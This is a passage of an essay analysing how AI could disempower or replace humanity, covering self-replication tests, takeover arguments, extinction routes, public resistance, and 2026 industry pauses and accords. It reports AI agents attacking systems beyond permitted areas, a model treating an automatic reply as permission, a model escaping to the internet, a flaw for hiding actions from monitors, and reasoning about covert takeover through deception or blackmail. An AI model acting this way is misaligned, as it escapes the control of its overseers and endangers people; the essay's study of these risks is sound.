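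Later tests suggest that this wasn't limited to one exercise. Help Net Security reports that AISI tested OpenAI's models in simulations with some of their safety filters switched off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the permitted area, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had worked out that no person had answered. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. These attacks weren't attempts at self-replication, but a system that sometimes oversteps its limits would be more worrying if it could also copy itself.

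### What AI still needs from people

An AI copy that has taken over a computer still needs people to keep that computer running. Data-centre technicians replace failed chips and repair cooling pumps. Electricity workers repair power lines after storms. Gas-fired power stations need a continuous supply of fuel, and nuclear ones need new fuel every year or two. People drive the lorries, crew the ships and work in the mines that supply all of this.

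Chips would be the hardest thing to replace. Most of the advanced ones come from a few factories, many of them in Taiwan. The machines that print their finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each contains over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The factories also need very pure chemicals and engineers who know from experience why a process has gone wrong. An AI system could learn much of what the engineers know, but it would still need a way to do physical work, such as replacing a leaking valve.

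AI systems wouldn't stop immediately if people disappeared. If 10% of the working chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, just under half would still work after seven years, and about a tenth after 22. The power supply would probably fail much sooner. A solar farm with batteries could keep a small data centre going for years, but a national grid without repair crews might fail in its first bad winter.

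We can learn little from the self-replication experiments about whether AI can do without people, because each one used machines that people had built and plugged in. The difference between copying itself and doing without people matters because, in an example from Lo and Zhao's model, AI lost its reason to help people once its ability to repair itself reached about a fifth of their ability to repair it. Restarting a program on another machine counts towards that ability only while other working machines exist.

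### How soon could robots do the work?

Factories already use millions of robots, mostly to repeat the same movements in places designed for them. Warehouse robots carry shelves across flat floors, and driverless taxis operate in some cities. Several companies are testing humanoid robots in factories. Repair work is harder to automate because every fault is a little different. A technician may have to reach behind a hot pipe, find a bolt that isn't on the drawing and notice that it is about to snap.

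Estimates of when AI could stop depending on people are much less reliable than forecasts about software. Farmer and Belin's 1991 guess would put the arrival of artificial organisms that can reproduce and evolve between 2041 and 2091. Software can already do both, at least in the laboratory, but no machine can yet make a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Korinek and Suh allow five years for machines to learn every kind of work, but this is an assumption rather than a forecast. AI could depend on people for a very long time if *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* is right about how much computing physical work needs.

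The time needed to build the robots is easier to estimate than the time needed to invent them. Suppose the mines, factories, power stations and transport that AI depends on employ 20 million people, and companies have 20,000 robots that can each replace one of them. The number of robots would have to double ten times, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and five if it doubles every six months. Converting existing factories might be quicker. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and if a tenth of that capacity made one robot in place of each vehicle, it would produce 20 million in a little over two years.

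People would have to design these robots, convert the factories and run them for most of that time. They might well do so, because a robot that can repair a power station would also be a profitable product. AI systems would then become physically independent through ordinary sales rather than by escaping. The abrupt route therefore depends partly on the gradual ones, since a rogue system could do without workers much more easily if businesses had already replaced most of them.

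### Could an AI system seize control suddenly?

The main argument that an AI takeover would be sudden is that a failed attempt would alert people, who would delete the system and watch its successors more closely. A capable system seeking control would therefore wait until it was almost certain to succeed, like the influence-seeking systems Christiano describes, and people would not see a series of small, failed takeovers they could learn from.

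The system would also need to be much more capable than anyone who might stop it. It could gain such a lead if AI sped up its own development. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. AISI considers it uncertain how far and how fast this will go. Suppose one generation of models takes four months to develop, and help from each generation cuts the next one's development time by 20%. The generations then take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, which add up to less than 20 months however many generations there are. If the remaining problems also get 25% harder each time, the effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and each new generation still takes four months.

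Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In a letter also dated 30 November, summarised by Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders told the British prime minister that AI could considerably speed up its own development as early as 2027. They cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. They also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They admitted that their conclusions were conjecture, and much of the evidence came from AI companies' own estimates.

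The main reply is that a system that thinks faster doesn't gain physical power at the same speed. A system that designed a better chip overnight would still have to wait months for a factory to make it. It would also have to deal with other capable AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments. If it drove away or killed the people who ran the power stations, it would soon lose the computers it ran on.

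This is a strong reply to the idea that AI could wipe people out next year and carry on alone. It is weaker against a seizure of power, because an AI system that ruled people could have them do the physical work. With enough money, it could hire electricians who didn't know who was paying them, and it could persuade or blackmail other people. Butler's machines ruled in much this way. But the system would be in trouble if its workers found out and refused to go on, as the KGB unit did in Moscow. It would have to keep its control secret, make people like it, or frighten them into working.

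The incidents of 2026 don't look much like the work of AI systems patiently hiding their intentions. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, which revealed that such agents were willing to do so, and people can learn from failures like that. This evidence is limited, though, because a system waiting for a better moment wouldn't have caused an incident. The incidents people discover will therefore mostly involve impatient or clumsy systems.

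Speed also matters less for AI's physical dependence on people than for the takeover itself. An AI system that seized control before robots could do the repairs would still need millions of people alive, fed and working. An early takeover would therefore be more likely to take away people's agency than to wipe out the population, at least until robots could do that work.

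## Would losing power lead to fewer people, or none?

People could lose all their influence and still live comfortably, like the well-kept horses and dogs in Butler's comparison. Kulveit and colleagues make the separate claim that people might eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive. Anyone who claims this has to explain what would kill people or stop them from having children, and why it would affect everyone.

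Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction strictly, as the point when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not qualify, because about 80 million would survive. Even if the only people left were too old to have children, humanity would not be extinct until the last of them died. An argument that humanity would go extinct therefore has to cover even the places that hardly depend on modern technology.

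Permanent disempowerment doesn't require any deaths, but it does have to be irreversible. Fifty years without influence wouldn't prove that it was. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild enough of their civilisation to secure its future.

They calculate the chance of a permanent loss by adding two cases. For extinction alone, this gives:

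chance of extinction = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to extinction) + chance of extinction without a catastrophe

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction, and there is an overall 1% chance of extinction without a catastrophe. The total chance of extinction is then 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from the case without a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. Extinction without a catastrophe is easy to overlook because births might fall slowly, or farmland might gradually be lost, without any one day that people would call a catastrophe.

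### Losing income or supplies

If wages fell below subsistence, people without savings would depend on the state or on charity. People with little power can starve even when there is food to buy. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept exporting grain and cattle from Ireland, whose people had little say in the British government. The population fell from about 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851, through death and emigration. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, where hungry people can vote and newspapers can embarrass ministers.

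Ireland still had four-fifths of its people, though. Lost income could cause extinction only if nobody could live without money, but hundreds of millions of people belong to families that grow much of their own food. They could still eat without wages, as long as they kept their land and water.

Losing supplies could kill people faster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how one failure can spread to others. Communications depend on electricity, deliveries depend on communications, and cities depend on deliveries of food. A breakdown in communications can also delay its own repair. A country might have enough lorries, fuel and engineers but be unable to get them to the right places. If the same AI systems ran these services everywhere and people had forgotten how to run the services themselves, a shared fault could starve cities on several continents at once.

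Such a failure could kill billions of people. But it would do the least harm to those who depended least on the failed services, and they could start again. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the research on these cascades comes from models of networks and doesn't establish a path to extinction.

### Losing land, energy and a habitable environment

Critch's story of the production web ends with extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the automated firms keep expanding after they stop needing human customers. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. In one version, countries with loose rules attract these firms and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Eventually, governments could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people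 who depend on them.

Current electricity use gives some idea of how far away this is. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects this to reach about 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to data from the energy think tank Ember cited by Switchgear Magazine, so data centres used about 1.5% of the total, and not all of that was for AI. The table shows what would happen if data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years.

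| Doublings since 2025 | Year | Data-centre use per year | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% of world electricity use |
| 1 | 2030 | 970 TWh | The IEA's projection for that year |
| 6 | 2055 | 31,000 TWh | All the electricity the world used in 2025 |
| 11 | 2080 | 990,000 TWh | The output of solar farms covering nearly as much land as the world's crops do now |
| 14 | 2095 | 7.9 million TWh | Enough waste heat to warm the planet about 1.4 times as much as doubling its carbon dioxide would |

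The land comparison assumes that a square kilometre of solar farm produces 0.07 TWh a year. The heat comparison assumes nuclear power stations, which release about three units of heat for every unit of electricity. Solar farms would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

Data centres would seriously compete with human needs for physical resources after six to eleven doublings of their electricity demand. That could happen sooner than the table suggests. The IEA reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that demand grew by 17% that year, a rate that would produce six doublings in just over 26 years. It could also take much longer, or never happen, because investors may lose interest and chips may become more efficient.

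Even six doublings needn't take anything from people, since the supply of electricity can grow too. Ember reports in *Global Electricity Review 2026* that clean sources grew fast enough to meet all the new demand in 2025. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, forecasts that world electricity use will double to 71,000 TWh by 2060. But poor people could face shortages long before the world as a whole does. If a data centre can pay more than a village for the same water or power, the village may go without even when national figures show no shortage.

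Oxygen loss is the least convincing item on Critch's list. Burning fuel at today's rate would take about 2,000 years to use up 7% of the oxygen in the air, and known fuel reserves would run out long before then. Heat and the loss of farmland are more plausible dangers. Of all the ways people might die out, an uninhabitable environment is the least likely to leave survivors, because it could reach everyone without anyone having to look for them.

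Writers on AI often compare people with animals that lost their homes to human building. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, gives the example of the Tecopa pupfish, a small fish that lived in hot springs in California. People wanted its springs for a resort, and the fish died out as a side effect rather than from overfishing. The example shows that extinction doesn't require hostility. But the pupfish lived in only a few springs, whereas people live on every continent and can move.

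Widespread animals have usually fared better. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the weight of all mammals, and that people have pushed many other species to the margins. Yet only 1–2% of mammal species have died out in the last five centuries; more often, species have survived in smaller numbers and in worse places.

Wild animals had one protection that people might lack. They breathe the same air as the humans who displaced them and can live at much the same temperatures, so humans had their own reasons not to make the air unbreathable or the climate unlivable. Those reasons would not apply to an industry run by and for machines.

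### How likely does Critch think this is?

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, Critch says he thinks there is about a 50% chance of "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and then die out from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He adds a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable AI systems, for a total 85% chance of extinction by 2050.

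These are Critch's personal judgements and aren't derived from data. The date is also hard to reconcile with the energy figures, because data centres' electricity use would have to double about every 27 months to reach eleven doublings by 2050. Pollution or war could kill people before land ran short, but each would need its own explanation of why nobody survived.

Critch's forecast also depends on some people accepting the outcome. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly tolerate the change and gain power from it, until they too die and AI systems replace them. This is a borderline case of undirected replacement, because some of these people might work towards the outcome as well as tolerate it. Critch bases his expectation partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. AI researchers who volunteer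 this opinion may not be representative of everyone else. One reader replies that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was coming.

### Having fewer children

A population can also shrink without anyone dying early. Women were already having far fewer children before AI companions existed. The German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) that women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2. Demographers usually attribute the decline to better schooling for girls, contraception, city life and fewer childhood deaths.

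The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, as summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. dpa-AFX was still using this projection in July 2026.

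Other forecasts have the world's population falling sooner. Wood Mackenzie cites the UN's low-birth scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Over a longer period, low fertility has a large effect. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before (1.4 ÷ 2.1). Ignoring age structure, 8 billion people would become

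8 billion × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 140 million

after ten generations, or roughly 280 years. After twenty generations there would be 2.4 million people, and after 57 there would be fewer than one. Extinction by this route would take about 1,600 years.

For low birth rates to end humanity, something would also have to keep fertility low for generations in every community, including those that reject the technology. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities that average three children per woman, and their descendants do the same. The world's population then falls to about 1.4 billion after six generations, but rises to nearly 3 billion after ten, with almost everyone coming from those communities. This isn't a forecast, since children often abandon their parents' habits.

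AI companions might lower fertility, and research so far on their social effects is mixed. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, though this may be because lonely people used it more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

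Neither study measured births, nor did *Who's in Charge?* (2026). A few weeks would be too short to show an effect on births. A better test would follow people for years and compare similar groups with and without companions. For companions alone to lower fertility from 2.2 to 1.4, they would have to prevent more than a third of births.

Falling births may contribute more to a loss of power than the other way around. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to give companies more reason to invest in automation, which could shift wealth from workers to owners. A country with few young people might hand over its care homes, farms and army to AI because it had nobody else to do the work.

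### Killing

AI could also make wars more likely or deadlier. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on how military AI could leave leaders less time to check whether a warning is real. Competition could add to the danger, because a group of countries that spent less on its people could spend more on weapons, and its rivals might copy it or attack before it got too strong.

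A war could kill most people without killing everyone. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly by ruining harvests. That would still leave more than a billion alive. For no one to survive, the killing would have to continue long after the fighting had achieved its purpose. If each wave killed 99% of the people still living, a population of 8 billion would fall to 80 million, then 800,000, then 8,000, then 80, and the survivors would be harder to find each time.

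An AI system might kill people deliberately because they could switch it off. This motive weakens once people can no longer threaten the system. But if it kills them while it still needs them for repairs, it may not survive either. The most dangerous time would therefore be after AI systems could do without people but before people had lost the means to resist. Even after people lost power, a system might still have a reason to kill them, to prevent them from ever building a rival.

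One reader of Critch's post doubts that slow industrial decline would be the cause of human extinction. The reader argues that technology advanced enough to replace every industry would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, deliberately or by accident. Critch agrees that a sudden loss of control is the more likely cause of any extinction completed within ten years. He expects industrial dehumanization to take longer.

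### Could people live on without power?

Supporting everyone might take only a small share of a rich AI economy's output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Giving 8 billion people $5,000 worth of food, housing and medicine each would cost $40 trillion, a third of that output. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest case for wages, it would be about 100 times as large after 28 years, and the same support would cost about a third of 1% of it.

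This assumes that the cost of keeping a person alive stays the same. Crops and pasture now cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. If better farming cut this to 20%, but land was what the AI economy lacked most, feeding people would still use a fifth of its scarcest resource, however rich it became in everything else. Supporting people would be cheap only if the scarcest resource were something they don't need, such as chips, or if they could get their food from much less land.

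A low cost is not in itself a reason to support people. Since 1970, rich countries have had a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never reached it. They still give some aid because many of their voters care at least a little about strangers. An AI system that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give them even a millionth of its income.

A little concern from people with power helped protect another desert fish, the Devils Hole pupfish, which was as powerless as the Tecopa pupfish. It lives in a single flooded cavern in Nevada, and its population has sometimes fallen below a hundred. When farmers' wells lowered the water, the American government went to court, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld limits on the pumping.

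For people to survive, only some of those in charge would have to care about them. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, an owner with 1% of the income could support all 8 billion people on a third of that income, although the owner's wealth would grow more slowly than that of less generous rivals. If everyone shared the cost, competition would matter much less. After a century, an economy that gave up a third of 1% of its size each year would still be about 72% as large as one that gave up nothing.

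The support would also have to last. If there were a 1% chance each year that it ended for good, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 90%. If the support ended, people without power couldn't vote to restore it or grow their own food on land they controlled, so they would have to hope that whoever was in charge changed their mind.

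## Would people see it happening and stop it?

People would find it much easier to stop the process while they still had votes and wages and could switch the machines off. They might fail because they didn't notice in time, or because they noticed and couldn't act. If a town council has drifted into approving whatever its software recommends, somebody needs to point this out. A company that knows it has handed over too many decisions, but would go bankrupt if it took them back, needs an agreement with its rivals.

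### The resistance that the scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios ignore most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He finds that both include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse, but little that would slow the decline, as a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but mainly to explain how AI could help the police prevent it.

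One thing missing is that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies, there may be a political reaction even if the real cause was bad management.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. But people whose jobs and savings depend on AI can organise too, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" defending AI against "anti-AI radicals".

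Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing one width of track, and later railways had to fit it. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

The scenarios also tend to treat the world as one society. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control the technology and what people hear about it. AI would have to displace people under all these governments for the loss to be worldwide.

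Finally, people have feelings about AI systems. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached to robots within days and took comfort from them while their mothers were away, although the robots couldn't speak. People who grow up with such companions might oppose restrictions on them. Others might rebel against an AI system that monitors them or tells them what to do. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat.

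The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms everything. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. It happens when their reaction is strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it, which could be years before the technological singularity. People who predict that AI will disempower humanity could therefore prompt a reaction that prevents it.

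Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. The Luddites, for example, lost. Attachment and lock-in could make AI harder to remove, and differences between countries could lead to an arms race. Jedlička accepts much of this. He says that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He doesn't estimate how strong any of these mechanisms is.

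### A dilemma that both sides can see

Suppose two competing firms each choose whether to hold back, by keeping people in charge of important decisions, or to automate those decisions. The table gives the value of each outcome to each firm.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

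Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by automating than by holding back, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This happens even if neither firm shares the successionists' wish to see people replaced.

Noticing the problem doesn't solve it, because both firms already know everything in the table. The resistance that Jedlička describes would help if it changed those numbers. For example, if strikes or boycotts cost an automating firm more than 1, both firms would do better not to automate.

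Firms can also have reason to hold back if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good. A firm that automates first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another round, it can expect to lose at least as much as it gains. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the chance must be at least 71% for this to hold. AI companies may not expect enough further rounds, because the first to automate its research might gain a lead that nobody could close.

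A regulator could fine firms that automate. If it catches every offender, a fine above 1 is enough to deter them, but if it catches only one in ten, the fine has to be above 10.

Verification may be enough without a fine if firms are afraid of what they are building. Suppose the fear of an accident makes automating alone worth only 2.5 instead of 4. A firm would then prefer to do whatever its rival does. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back too. Being able to check on the rival could give it that confidence.

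Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes competition can also reward restraint, though he now wants a law as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this "Race to the Top" adds a bonus for holding back, and a bonus above 1 would solve the dilemma.

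### Stopping and starting in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from the game, because a firm that holds back alone gets the worst result.

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because those tools didn't exist yet, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Evidently many people inside the companies could see the danger of moving too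 fast, though their letter was about losing control of rapidly improving AI rather than about people slowly losing influence.

Companies then showed that they could stop on their own, at least briefly. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

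In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

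The simple game doesn't predict this, but an incident can change the numbers by threatening a company with lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Outsiders had limited ability to check the repairs. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its safeguards in live use, but The Straits Times notes that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

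These pauses all followed incidents that engineers could date and investigate. People could lose influence slowly without any such incident. For example, a ministry's officials could stop reading the recommendations they approve without triggering any alarm.

Leaders also began to say publicly that they wanted to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having industry and democratic governments control the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such statements can help in the version of the game where each firm is willing to hold back if the other does, because they raise each firm's confidence in the other, but they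 change nothing in the original version, because a firm can promise to hold back and then automate.

### The accord and what followed

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and it has no common auditor or standard way of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

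The companies agreed to watch particularly for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for models that break into other systems. All of these could produce a visible incident. A company could satisfy its auditor on all of them while its products took over most of the decisions in a national government. The government's review might be broader. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new "Super Intelligence Force" will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

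After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The strongest evidence that a company will slow down without an incident came on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

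The delay was only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But a false claim would carry some legal risk, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share offering prospectus.

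Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Those releases matter because gradual disempowerment depends on how people use AI as well as how capable the next model is. If every company stopped training new models today, a bank could still spend the next five years replacing its loan officers with the models it already has.

Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI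 would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and require proof of adequate safeguards at each one. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, a problem that verification would address.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply and small ones couldn't. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that the authorities might treat a slowdown arranged among the companies themselves as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

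Others think the proposals are too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research now to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that people can make the risks very small by making the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

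Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios column republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The expectation of powerful AI had already changed what companies said and, for a few weeks at a time, what they did. This gives Jedlička some support, but it is far from the social singularity he describes, because each company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

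### Which safeguard would block which route?

A government could pass all of Amodei's proposals and still miss a slow loss of influence. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions naturally put visible crises first. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention, until nobody is left who could recognise a slower problem. In his simulation, the decline in people's ability to govern becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if people can challenge AI decisions and some attention is reserved for the most important problems. These figures come from equations he chose rather than from data, so they are no guide to when this might actually happen.

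**Measuring human influence** could warn people that they are losing it. A government could publish how much of its revenue comes from people's work, and how often officials overturn an AI system's recommendations. If officials overturned 4% of recommendations last year and 0.5% this year, the software may have improved, or the officials may have stopped looking. An auditor could find out by adding 100 deliberately wrong recommendations to their workload each year. If officials caught 80 last year and only 30 this year, they are checking less carefully. Voters and newspapers would then have evidence to react to. A public body would probably have to do the measuring, because people who benefit from checks on AI tend to leave others to fund them. Measurement would do little against a sudden takeover, which could be over before the next annual report.

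**Requiring human decisions** would address the loss of influence over governments more directly. Sahoo wants people to deliberate on the most important public choices themselves, even if AI would be faster, because people who stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. An official who has to approve 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to deliberate. The rule would work better for a few decisions that deserve the time, such as whether to go to war or whom to send to prison. It would be hardest to keep where rivals don't have to follow it. Sahoo would also use the constitution to protect budgets for prevention, and would restrict companies' political speech so that firms that grow rich from AI couldn't use their money to get the rules repealed.

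**Spreading ownership** of AI companies would help people who lost their wages. It could also change the two-firm game. A fund that owned both firms on behalf of every citizen would get 6 if both held back, 5 if one automated and 4 if both did, so it would do best if both held back. (Competition authorities distrust shared ownership because such a fund might also gain if both firms raised their prices.) But unless the fund could make managers obey, people would get dividends without any control.

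**Licensing the replication of AI systems** targets blind selection and rogue copies. A regulator could require developers to register large groups of agents, and ban the release of self-replicating ones, as Boudry suggests. But it would have little control over models people had already downloaded. Licences also wouldn't prevent displacement through ordinary business, because an AI system that replaced an accounts department could be licensed.

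**International verification** would address the fear that a country which slows down will fall behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but they couldn't determine from either whether a model was dangerous. AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

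Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding limits, and that governments could start by being more open with one another about their military AI. The United States and China have taken a small step toward this by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help prevent a malfunction from starting a war, but neither country would have a reason to use it if its own citizens were slowly losing influence.
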